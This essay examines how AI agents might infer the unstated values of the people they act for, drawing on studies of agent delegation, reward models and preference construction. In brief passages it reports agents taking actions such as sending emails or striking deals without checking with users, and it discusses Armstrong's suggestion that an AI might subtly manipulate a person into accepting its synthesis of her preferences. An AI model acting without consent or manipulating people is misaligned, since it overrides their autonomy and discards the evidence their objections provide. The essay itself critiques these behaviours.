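# Inferring the Values of People Who Cannot State Them

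## What does it mean to infer the values of someone who cannot state them?

Inferring a person's values means working out what matters to her from evidence other than her own full account, such as her choices, her answers to small questions, and the reasons she gives. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and families do something similar for relatives too ill to speak. Computer scientists have begun studying the problem because AI systems now act for people as well as answering them. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls this value inference and divides it into finding out which values bear on a situation, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining many people's rankings into one. An AI that acts for a single person faces only the first two tasks.

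Suppose a woman moving to a new city for work asks an AI agent (a program that can search, send messages and fill in forms by itself) to find her a flat with two bedrooms, for at most £1,500 a month, within forty minutes of the office. On the first evening, the agent finds a flat that meets all three limits, but it is on the ground floor beside a main road, and the landlord wants a deposit by midnight. It also finds one for £1,560, four streets from her sister. Her instructions allow the first flat and exclude the second, and she might well be annoyed by both results. She said nothing about noise, her sister, or landlords who hurry her. The agent could ask about each of these, and about whatever the next listing raises, but then she would more or less be doing the search herself.

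Longer instructions help only up to a point. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) observe that people delegate through short requests such as "fix a piece of code", which leave a good deal to the agent's discretion. They regard this as unavoidable. Anthropic plans for it in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to shape its Claude models. The document tells the model to attend to "background desiderata", implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked about her goals, and to respect her right to decide matters within her own life. These two instructions can conflict, as when a flat is £60 over her budget but close to her sister.

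### What people hand over

Most delegation to agents is still technical. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of about 177,000 tools that agents can use, found that 67% were for software development and IT. People also delegate personal errands, though less often. Of the 73 experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues, 84% used agents to build software features, 55% for administrative tasks and 53% for planning and organisation. (Nearly half were software engineers, so the sample leans towards code.) The tasks are also getting longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of usage data from OpenAI's agent Codex, found that a growing share of users delegated work that would take an experienced person more than a full day. Work of that length involves many small decisions that nobody wrote down.

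The largest body of evidence on everyday use comes from *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The study used language models to pick out first-person accounts from 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments written between January and April 2026, and to label each one with the value at stake and whether the user's experience had upheld it. Of the resulting 73,093 posts, about a fifth involved autonomy, about a fifth dependability, and 14% affordability. The models labelled the value as upheld in 55% of posts overall, but the rate varied widely with the outcome the user reported. It was 68% for posts about getting the task done, 29% for those about the labour of supervising the agent, and 11% for those about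 exposure to risk.

In the posts, one user was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent. Another let it run email outreach under a standing rule, "nothing sends without a human". A third discovered a bill for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was on the schedule, something nobody thinks to forbid in advance. Ma and colleagues counted posts, not people, and those who write about their agents on Reddit are hardly typical. They also coded values, so their figures do not show what share of users hand over an inbox or a house hunt. The posts do show that people already give agents access to money and correspondence, and that many of their complaints concern spending, access and permission, which short instructions tend not to cover.

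### The terms

A *principal* is the person on whose behalf an AI or a human agent acts, such as the flat-hunter or someone who sends a friend to an auction with a budget. (Askell and colleagues also apply the word to companies that build products on Claude.) A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, whether a person states it, shows it by choosing, or is assigned it by someone else. The flat-hunter prefers the top-floor flat to the ground-floor one. A *value* is something a person treats as important across many situations and can give as a reason for preferring one option to another. Privacy might be one of the flat-hunter's values, and would explain both her preference for the top floor and her habit of leaving her phone number off forms.

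The reason for her preference matters when the options change. If she likes the top floor for its privacy, a ground-floor flat behind a high wall may suit her just as well, but if she likes it for the light, the wall makes that flat worse. An agent that has recorded only her preference for the top floor cannot tell whether to show her the ground-floor flat.

A person may be unable to state a value when asked and still recognise it as her reason as soon as somebody names it. In this broad sense, she can give the value as a reason even though she cannot state it.

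*Elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to express preferences or values, including its wording, format and order. A letting agent could elicit a renter's preferences by handing her a form with tick-boxes, or by walking her round three flats and listening to her grumble, and the two methods may suggest different values. A *narrow query* is a small, closed question whose answer helps someone learn about her wider values, such as "this flat or that one?" or "score this kitchen out of 100". An *inferred goal* is one that an AI infers from her answers or behaviour and pursues for her, without her having stated it. If she turns down four flats that face the street and the agent begins to filter for quiet bedrooms, quiet has become an inferred goal.

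### Preferences in place of values

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, have mostly dropped the distinction between preferences and values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the view that an AI is aligned with a single principal when it satisfies her preferences as fully as it can.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers to find out how alignment researchers think about values. They started with four heavily cited works, most of them about training AI on human feedback. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these works and kept those centrally concerned with value alignment. Two team members read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, yet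 90% treated values as measurable. Most papers (82%) used preferences in place of values, only 9% used principles as the basis, and 91% did not say whose values they meant.

Some of this follows from how the team chose its sample. Papers that cite work on preference training tend to discuss preferences, and a search that started from moral philosophy would have found different papers. The readers also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but even if every disputed paper contained a definition, more than half of the papers in the sample would still lack one. The result on whether papers treat values as fixed or changing is less reliable, because the readers agreed on that only about half the time.

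The standard methods learn which of two things a person picks, but usually not why she picks it. This may do little harm if she can explain herself when the system goes wrong, but it matters much more if she cannot.

### Why a person may be unable to say

Someone who cannot state her values often knows them but cannot call them to mind. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in a decision, then had them tick whatever was relevant on a master list. The most telling of their three studies concerned a summer internship the students were choosing at the time. Twenty-eight of them had a week to think about it, with a reminder partway through. On average they ticked 14.8 objectives, but their own lists had covered fewer than half of these. They rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance,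 against 7.4 for the ones they had thought of. In another study, on choosing a business school, 35% of the students had left out the objective they later ranked first.

A sceptic can reply that people shown a list of attractive aims will tend to tick them. The internship students rated a decoy objective, mentoring other employees, only 2.9, which suggests that they rated with some care, although the decoy was not on the list they ticked. Mittal and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked agent users to recall failures. Without prompting, only half of the 73 users could describe a specific failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds under study. After reading short scenarios, users reported having met all 23.

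This is the easiest case ethically, because the principal can check the inference herself, and prompts help her do so. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, traced the objectives people leave out to not thinking broadly or deeply enough. They found that people listed more objectives when they were given category names to work from, or were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. An agent can leave the decision with the flat-hunter by showing her "quiet street, natural light, near family" and waiting for her answer, and it has little excuse for skipping this step.

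Her values may instead be vague. She wants a quiet area, but there may be no fact about how quiet it has to be. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference, and presents this as something that can happen when people are uncertain. Vague values would produce such choices, but so would boredom, and we can't tell which is responsible from the choices alone. When a value is vague, several more precise versions fit it equally well, so whoever picks one is making a decision, even if it looks like a measurement. Who decides hardly matters for traffic noise, but it matters a lot for "a good school" or "a dignified old age".

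Her values may also conflict. She may be able to say clearly that she values both closeness to her sister and a life of her own, but have no settled ranking between them. Rankings also change with circumstances. Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order in a pandemic. Her past choices are evidence of how she has traded one value against another under the conditions of the time. If an agent infers from them how much weight she gives each value, and applies those weights to the choice of a new flat, it has settled the conflict for her. One can reasonably hold that settling such conflicts is a large part of running one's own life. But she has forty listings to get through, and may be glad to have the agent settle the minor conflicts.

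Sometimes a person cannot state her values on a matter because she has never considered it. Until recently, for example, few people had reason to think about whether a program should carry a debit card for them. Liscio and colleagues note that people can often express their values only in concrete situations, and that values can emerge in the process. Her answer may then be a constructed preference, one that she forms while answering. Inferring her values in such a case means predicting what she would come to think, and an agent that acts on the prediction takes away her occasion to think about it. It would usually be better for the agent to ask her and give her some time.

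Finally, she may have lost the capacity to state her values, as some patients with dementia have, or never had it. Asking more questions will not help her, and doing nothing also has consequences for her. Inferring her values can then be the most respectful thing her carers can do, though it would be presumptuous with the flat-hunter. If she used to speak for herself, they can draw on her letters, her habits and her friends' memories. But if she could never give reasons, the definition of a value above may not apply to her, and her carers may have little to go on except what comforts or distresses her.

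These conditions can look the same because each leaves a blank on the form. An agent that sees only the blank cannot tell whether a woman forgot to mention noise or is torn about living near her sister. It should remind her about noise if she forgot, but leave the choice to her if she is torn.

### Three questions to keep apart

The student who forgot an objective plausibly has something to infer, but a person who has never thought about the matter may not. A program's output will not settle whether she does, because software that fits a ranking to her answers will generally produce one even if she had none before.

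Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company tried something close to inferring unstated values with its own staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell and what they might buy. Each person's answers became the instructions for an agent, and the agents then struck 186 deals over real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total, without checking back with the employees. People were broadly satisfied. One man's agent judged his taste well but misjudged what he needed, and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

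The participants' satisfaction is weaker evidence than it looks. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a less capable model, which got them measurably worse prices, but they rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. The participants were volunteers from an AI company with $100 each, but if people cannot tell when an agent has got them a bad deal on a second-hand bicycle, their satisfaction is a doubtful test of whether it has understood what they value.

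Correctly inferring what someone wants does not give permission to act on it. An assistant might predict her employer's email word for word and still have no right to send it. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes a study in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five chores, including comparing internship offers and emailing a professor. Students regretted actions that the agent took without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. The email drew the strongest wish for the agent to ask beforehand, 4.65 on a five-point scale, and the sharpest drop in trust. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction. The researchers suggest that students reacted more strongly to the email because it reaches someone else and cannot be recalled. A study of 20 students working with mock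 documents and a test account cannot establish that in general.

An agent can also have permission to make a choice without knowing whether it fits the person's values. If the flat-hunter has told her agent to take any place that meets her three limits before Friday, the agent may sign for the ground-floor flat without knowing how she feels about main roads.

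## How do a person's answers to narrow questions become an AI's goal?

An agent can learn more than the flat-hunter's three limits by showing her pairs of flats and asking which she would rather have. But each reply covers only two flats, and she may have hundreds to choose from. To get from her replies to flats she has never seen, designers usually have the agent give every flat a score. They list the features that might matter to her, such as rooms and commuting time, give each feature a weight, and add up:

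score = (weight per room × number of rooms) − (weight per minute × minutes of commuting)

People do not always pick the option they like better, so the standard model links scores to choices by probability. The chance that she picks flat A over flat B is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If the two flats score the same, the chance that she picks A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%, and if A is three points ahead, 95%. Software looks for the weights that make her replies most probable. The agent then searches for the flat that scores highest under those weights, so the scoring rule has become its inferred goal.

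### What two answers leave open

Suppose a tenant answers two narrow queries. She prefers three rooms with a 30-minute commute to two rooms with a 20-minute commute, so an extra room is worth more than 10 minutes to her. But she prefers two rooms with a 20-minute commute to three rooms with a 60-minute commute, so the extra room is worth less than 40 minutes. The agent then finds a four-room flat with a 70-minute commute. Would she take it over the two-room flat with a 20-minute commute?

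The far flat offers two more rooms for 50 more minutes. If a room is worth 15 minutes to her, the extra rooms make up for only 30 minutes, and she prefers the near flat. If a room is worth 35 minutes, they make up for 70, and she prefers the far flat. To get probabilities, we can give each room a weight of 1. At 15 minutes a room, each minute has a weight of 1/15, and the far flat scores 1.33 points lower than the near one (2 − 50/15).

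| Worth of one extra room | Far flat's lead in points | Chance that she picks the far flat |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −1.33 | 21% |
| 25 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 35 minutes | 0.57 | 64% |

All three rates fit both of her answers. A designer who takes the midpoint of 10 and 40 gets 25 minutes a room, which happens to make the near flat and the far one tie. It would be better for the agent to also ask her whether she prefers three rooms at 45 minutes or two at 20. Her answer will put the rate above or below 25, which is enough to choose between the flats, provided that a fourth room is worth as much to her as a third.

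The designer chose to make the weighted sum count every room alike, and nothing she has said supports or contradicts that choice. She may want the third room as a study and have no particular use for a fourth. Suppose the third room is worth 35 minutes to her and the fourth a third as much. The two rooms together then make up for about 47 minutes, and the near flat wins after all. So a designer who lets each additional room count for less could send her to a different flat using the same two answers.

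The percentages also depend on the weight of 1 per room, which she did not choose either. Doubling both weights keeps the same trade-off between rooms and minutes, but changes the 21% to 6% and the 64% to 76%. Her two answers cannot determine how large the weights should be, because they are consistent with each other and larger weights always fit consistent answers better. Software would keep raising the weights indefinitely unless the designer set a limit. An agent's 95% confidence in a flat may therefore depend as much on its designer's settings as on how strongly the tenant prefers it.

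With forty answers instead of two, the agent could estimate the rate fairly well and check whether a fourth room counts for less. The designer's model matters most when there are few questions, or when the options go well beyond what the questions covered.

### Scores for text

Developers of language models use the same formula to score text, where nobody could list the relevant features in advance. In the method Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then add a small layer to a language model so that it reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a single number. They call the result a reward model.

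The formula above converts the reward model's scores for the two answers into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person preferred. If the two answers score the same, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer is two points ahead, and rises to 2.13 if it is two points behind. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. Developers use those scores to train another language model to write answers that score highly.

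The added layer still computes a weighted sum, but of many internal quantities that the network has learned and nobody has named. This makes the result harder to dispute. The tenant can look at "35 minutes a room" and say that it is far too high, but a reward model contains no such figure. Its scores are also purely relative, since, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted choices. A choice between two bad answers is recorded in the same way as a choice between two good ones, so the difference is lost unless someone asks about it separately. Lambert describes the score as at best a proxy for what people want, and warns that a model can over-optimise it.

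### Telling a preference from a mistake

The formula also assumes that the tenant usually picks the flat she values more and that her mistakes are random. If she habitually chose against her own wishes, the formula would give the highest scores to the wrong flats.

Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's goal. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goal from what she does. Her actions depend both on her goal and on how she turns goals into actions, which they call her planner. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the goal and the planner from them.

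A tenant who always chooses the nearer flat may want a short commute and be good at getting what she wants. But a tenant who wanted a long commute, and always chose the worst way to get one, would make the same choices. The scoring formula fits both equally well, because if the designer reverses the sign of every score, and also the sign in front of the difference between scores, the predicted chance of each choice stays the same. An AI that competently pursued the reversed goal would find the tenant a tiny flat with a long commute.

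Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not solve the problem. The anti-rational tenant takes hardly any longer to describe than the rational one (it needs two extra minus signs), and a general preference for simplicity cannot separate the true pairing of goal and planner from others that would lead an AI to serve her very badly. More data won't help either, because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes, no evidence will ever change the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. Either theory works equally well for prediction, but the choice between them matters a great deal once an AI acts on the goal.

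We dismiss the anti-rational tenant because of what we already know about people, not because of anything in her record of choices. Choices alone don't settle less obvious cases either. Suppose the flat-hunter turns down almost every flat she views in the evening. She may care about daylight, in which case the agent should look for south-facing rooms, or she may be tired and irritable after work, in which case it should book viewings on Saturday morning. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that designers have to add "normative" assumptions to the observations, about which choices express a person's goals and which are mistakes.

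The agent could ask her about the evening viewings, and in practice it should. But to use her reply, it must also assume that she knows why she turned the flats down and is willing to say. That assumption is usually reasonable for flats, but less so for matters on which people deceive themselves or when their answers change with the wording of the question.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, followed this result with a research agenda in June 2019. Since designers could not work out a person's preferences from her behaviour, he proposed looking for them in the way she thinks. He acknowledged that this was itself a normative assumption, which designers choose to make without the facts requiring it.

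He starts with partial preferences. A person has a partial preference when they picture two versions of a situation that differ in a single respect and judge one better than the other. The flat-hunter might picture herself lying awake while lorries go past, and dislike it. Each partial preference has a direction and a strength, and the strengths determine how the preferences are combined later.

At any given moment she has hardly any of these in mind. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes reaching the others by considering how she would react to a brief prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television in the background. The prompt may raise an issue that is new to her, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them suddenly turned up. But it has to be short and the first such prompt within a short period, perhaps a week,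 so that her reaction stays close to her first, unvarnished response. A longer exchange would give the AI more power to change her values instead of reflecting them, and the AI could then record a view it had talked her into as her own.

A complicated answer to a short question can contain several preferences. Armstrong imagines being asked whether ten firefighters should run a 10% risk of all dying to save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame. In his answer, he considers the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the firefighters' ages and the risks they have accepted. He would count this as a bundle of partial preferences linked by a way of reasoning, not as one preference about relics.

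No one could show a person every possible prompt, so the AI would have to estimate her reactions from whatever evidence it had. Most of the answers in the final product would therefore be predictions of what she would have thought.

The AI would then combine these partial preferences into a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every way the world might go. It would work roughly as follows:

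1. It works out what her mental pictures refer to in the real world, for instance what she has in mind when she thinks of "a quiet street".
2. It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations she has not pictured. A fear of walking down a certain alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
3. It puts the preferences on a common scale, gives less weight to those about extreme or unfamiliar situations, and adds them up. Where they conflict, the sum should produce a compromise.
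4. It adjusts the weights to fit her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

The AI would also correct for false beliefs. If a woman wants to date a particular man because she thinks he will make her happy and respected, the AI would record happiness and respect as her goals, and steer her away from him if she is wrong about him. This may well be good advice, but it isn't what she asked for, and an AI with the final say over which of her wishes rest on errors has a good deal of power over her life.

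Armstrong wants a single function because human preferences will probably settle into some stable form anyway, and he would rather start from a stable synthesis than let them drift into one. Whether anyone should remove a person's inconsistencies at all is a separate question. He is open about how much the designer contributes, and explained in discussion with readers that he speaks of synthesising or constructing the function rather than learning it. One reader had said more starkly that once designers have fixed a procedure and a model of the person, she has no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its result against.

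If so, it is hard to say what an error in the finished function would be. Armstrong answers that the function's broad outlines matter more than its details. If people can see that total loneliness is a bad outcome, a capable AI should see it too, so even a rough synthesis would rule out the worst results. That seems plausible for catastrophes. It helps less when someone is choosing between a flat near her sister and a life of her own, because both options are acceptable and the choice depends entirely on the details.

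Critics doubted that the scheme would get that far. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, compares it to early work on image recognition, in which researchers designed features by hand and were outperformed by large models that learned their own. The reply also suggests that much of the difficulty may lie in the first step, because an AI would already need to understand people very well to extract a partial preference together with the mental picture behind it. Finally, it questions the step that uses people's views about their own preferences, since people often say things about how to weigh their values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them.

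Another reader asked Armstrong whether his short questions would reveal hidden preferences or push people into choices they might have made differently on another day. He replied that they would do a bit of both. He expected answers to new questions to contradict one another more often than answers to familiar ones, but thought the pattern of contradictions would still be informative.

Armstrong also foresaw that a person is likely to reject a machine's account of what she really prefers, simply because it comes from a machine. He suggested involving her in the construction to make her more likely to accept the result. He also raised the possibility that, if the function seemed safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate her towards it. A reader objected that she would trust the AI less if she found out. More basically, her refusal may be the best evidence available that the synthesis is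 wrong, and an AI that manipulates her into accepting it discards that evidence. Armstrong gave the whole approach a little over a 10% chance of working.

### Values that never show in behaviour

Even if the tenant's answers were perfectly reliable, they would cover very little of what she cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he never has, so nothing he has done shows it. An AI that learned only from his behaviour would have to predict this value from his other values. The more an AI can do, the more often it will face outcomes that the person it learned from has never encountered.

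An AI can sometimes use statistics about other people to infer what a person has not said. Spotify can recommend a band to someone who has never heard it, because many listeners with similar tastes have. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works for choices that depend on personal circumstances, or for events without precedent. He instead starts from the observation that people value many things for the sake of other things. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health.

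In his formula, an outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus the value of any change it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam counts having the flu as 100 points worse than not having it, and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccination is then worth 20 points to her (0.2 × 100). If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing. A system that saw her get the injection and recorded "likes being vaccinated" would miss her reason for getting it, and could not infer that she would also want to avoid a sick colleague.

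The same reasoning would help with the fourth room. An agent that knows only the tenant's choices has to guess whether a fourth room is worth as much to her as the third. If it knows she wants a study, it can infer that one extra room will do. But if she wants space for her parents and her brother to stay at the same time, the fourth room may be worth more to her than the third. The agent might learn more by asking her once about her reasons than by asking her to compare ten more pairs of flats.

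De Font-Reaulx makes a philosophical case, with a formula but no experiment, and his examples are easy because almost everybody wants to avoid scorpions and influenza. It is much harder to predict whether a particular woman would like living near her sister, because people want closeness for different reasons and in different amounts. The method requires her beliefs as well as her values, and beliefs can be false. He describes a man who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help the man get cigarettes.

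### Inference without questions

An agent can also infer what someone values from what she already says and does, without asking narrow questions. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried this in *AI and My Values* with 20 people, whose average age was 23. For about a month, the participants texted with "Day", a chatbot the researchers built on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to talk like a good friend. The instructions did not mention values. Each participant sent an average of 159 messages, on topics such as work, Thai food and video games.

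Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire that measures 19 values, including security, tradition and achievement, with 57 items. A language model then read each person's chats and completed the same questionnaire on their behalf. On a scale from 1 to 6, it gave the same score as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, which the researchers describe as moderate.

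The 64% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people each rolling a die would come within one point of each other 44% of the time. Agreement is also easy to reach on items where nearly everyone gives similar answers. For the value of thinking for oneself, the model came within a point of the participants in 75% of cases, but it scored 0.01 on a measure that discounts chance agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It scored highest on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

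Some of the model's errors were systematic. It overstated how much participants valued autonomy and understated how much they valued tradition and power, a bias that Yun and colleagues suggest came from its training data. It also tended to treat silence as indifference. One man had never talked about national security, so the model rated its importance to him as 2, while he had rated it 5. Another had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, which the model treated as a sign that he did not care about being wealthy. Such errors are a serious weakness in a method that relies on casual conversation, because people rarely mention what they take for granted, just as the flat-hunter did not mention noise.

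The questionnaire is an imperfect standard, and some of the disagreements may have been the participants' mistakes. One woman realised that she had misread several items. Another had scored herself 5 on caring for nature, saw the model's 2, and conceded that she did little about it. But the man who had never mentioned national security also began to doubt his own answer after reading the model's explanation, which was essentially that the subject had not come up. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, though this reflects how persuasive they found the experience as well as how accurate the inferences were. When they compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their questionnaire answers and 5 preferred the one the model had produced from their chats.

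Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, went further and tried to infer people's motives from how they use their computers. Their software takes screenshots over several days, and a language model turns these into short observations of what the user did. Another model groups observations that recur or conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. One observation can belong to several groups. For example, if the model pairs a user's juggling of administrative tasks with her volunteering for extra work in the lab, it may infer a habit of taking on too much. If it pairs the juggling with a pile of unfinished high-priority tasks, it may infer procrastination instead. The software then applies the same procedure to each day's proposed motives to find those that hold across days.

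Nine participants rated these inferred motives and the output of an earlier system that mostly reported facts about them. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave the motives 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for the factual statements. The motives scored slightly lower for accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, but this difference could be due to chance. One user in a later test said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. However, people are often quick to recognise themselves in general remarks about character, as readers of horoscopes do. A stricter test would include some motives inferred for somebody else.

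For the later test, Zhao and colleagues built an agent called Dawn, which used the inferences to suggest tasks it could do for 12 new participants. They compared its suggestions with those of an agent that knew only the immediate task. For a user who was writing a project report, the other agent offered an outline with sources. Dawn had inferred that she drifted to social media when unsure of her work, and offered to break the report into small steps with planned breaks. Participants rated both agents' suggestions equally useful in the moment, at 4.87 out of 7, but rated Dawn's higher for meeting their underlying needs, at 4.60 against 3.84.

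Dawn's advantage depends on getting the motive right, and the software had only a few days of evidence. One woman's screenshots came from her spring break, and she said the inferences described who she was then, not how she generally saw herself. Another participant was told that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and that this was a problem. He briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much. He then agreed that the two competed for his time, but did not agree that this was a problem. The screenshots could show how he divided his evenings, but the model added the judgement that he ought to divide them differently.

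## Do people have the values before they are asked?

The man who cooked with his friends could reject the model's judgement because he already had a view about his evenings. People often have no such view to check an inference against. Suppose the flat-hunter's agent asks how many extra minutes of commuting she would accept for a quieter street, and she replies "ten". The agent can't tell from that number whether she had known it for years or came up with it while reading the question.

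In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic retells a story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks research on preferences mostly supports the third umpire. Economists have generally sided with the other two.

### Discovery through practice

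In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed that people can have stable preferences and still give inconsistent answers at first because they are inexperienced. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, people have to discover what they want through practice. They act on impulse when a choice is unfamiliar. If they can repeat the choice, see the results and have something at stake, their choices become more consistent and fit their preferences better. Eventually they also take into account how sensibly other people are choosing.

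Someone who has rented six flats usually knows that she can put up with a small kitchen but not with living on a main road, and she feels that she found this out about herself.

The experimental support comes from attempts to eliminate a well-known inconsistency, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Slovic recounts that it persisted when economists raised the stakes, laid the money on the desk in front of participants, and let them trade gambles in an experimental market. Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, finally eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott would expect people to discover their preferences under roughly these conditions.

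People can learn to be consistent without learning what they want. Suppose a woman owns gamble B and would rather have gamble A, but values A at £6 and B at £9. An experimenter can let her swap B for A, buy A from her for £6, and sell her B for £9. She then has B again and is £3 poorer, and the experimenter can repeat this until she notices. She can stop the losses by lowering her price for B, raising her price for A, or choosing B over A. All three work equally well, so her new consistency is no evidence that she picked the one that fits what she wanted all along.

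If people who started from different answers ended up at the same one, that would be better evidence for discovery, but in at least one kind of case they don't. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, discuss anchoring, in which an irrelevant number that people consider beforehand pulls the prices they give towards it. They cite work by Ariely, Prelec and Loewenstein as evidence that this effect persists despite incentives, experience and market feedback. If so, two people with the same tastes could settle on steady, sensible-looking prices that differ only because they considered different numbers first.

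Plott had already conceded, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, that direct tests can refute the theory of rational choice. He thought economists were right to keep it because no alternative accomplished as much. That is a good reason to use the theory to predict markets, since a market can reach a sensible price even if several traders are confused. It is a weaker reason for an agent acting on behalf of one person to rely on the theory, because that person may be confused.

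Plott's hypothesis is most plausible for things people buy again and again. Someone who buys coffee every week soon tastes the result, each purchase is much like the last, and a bad bag costs her only a few pounds. Deciding whether to move a parent into a care home differs in all these ways, and she never sees how the alternative would have gone. It is also unclear what would count as feedback on that decision. If she enjoys the coffee, that is good evidence that she wanted it. If she feels content a year after moving her mother, she may have acted on her values, or she may have got used to the result. To tell which, she would already need a view about what she owed her mother. Renting a flat falls somewhere in between, because people learn from it but most move only a few times.

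If people have preferences before they are asked, an agent with the wrong goal has made a measurement error. Suppose it infers that a tenant would trade 25 minutes of commuting for a room, when the true figure is 15. It may be able to correct the error with more questions or a few practice viewings. This assumes that careful questioning will bring out opinions people already hold but have not put into words or numbers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called this assumption an "article of faith" in *Knowing What You Want* (1980).

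### Construction to suit the task

Slovic claims that people often form a preference while answering. His claim is about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and homes.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992) argue in *Behavioral Decision Research* that people construct preferences in different ways because they have several methods of choosing and use whichever suits the task. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, attribute this to limited processing capacity. To compare forty listings on eight features each, the flat-hunter would have to take in 320 facts and weigh them against one another. She is much more likely to rule out everything above £1,500, then everything too far from the office, and look properly at what remains. The price limit rules out the £1,560 flat near her sister before she considers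 its location.

If the agent instead shows her just that flat and the one on the main road, she can compare them feature by feature, and £60 may seem a small amount to pay to live four streets from her sister. Each method is sensible for the amount of information in front of her. But an agent that learned from the long list would infer a strict budget, while one that learned from the pair would infer a strong wish to be near family.

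The kind of answer people must give also affects which considerations weigh most. When people choose between two options, Slovic explains, they tend to favour whichever is better on the most important feature, because this takes little effort and is easy to justify. When they name a price, they tend to start from an amount of money in the description and adjust it, usually imprecisely. In an experiment he published in 1975, participants first adjusted pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until the two seemed equally good. When they chose between these options in a later session, they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important feature, although choices between equally good options should have followed no pattern.

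Pricing a gamble and choosing between gambles seem to differ in what people consider, as well as in how they express their values. In an experiment that Slovic also describes, Schkade and Johnson used software to record what participants looked at while judging gambles. Participants whose answers conflicted had spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing. This counts against the view that people have a fixed value in mind and are just bad at translating it into prices or scores.

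Weber and Johnson suggest that this happens because people decide by asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory, usually without noticing, and the task affects the order of the questions. Someone selling a house thinks first of its good points, while a buyer may start with its drawbacks. The order matters because recalling some things makes it temporarily harder to recall competing ones. An agent that asks "which of these would you pick?" may therefore get a different ranking from one that asks "which can I rule out?" Weber and Johnson conclude that people build their preferences on each occasion from a lasting store of memories, rather than building them from nothing or carrying them around complete.

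Conflicting answers show that some of them are not plain reports of a preference, but they cannot show that there was no preference to report. If two thermometers disagree, we conclude that at least one of them is faulty, not that the patient has no temperature. Still, anyone defending discovery needs some reason to trust one format over another, and Slovic points out that the experiments do not establish that choices are genuine and prices distorted. We can work out which thermometer is faulty because we know how heat affects mercury, but we have no comparable knowledge about a preference between two flats.

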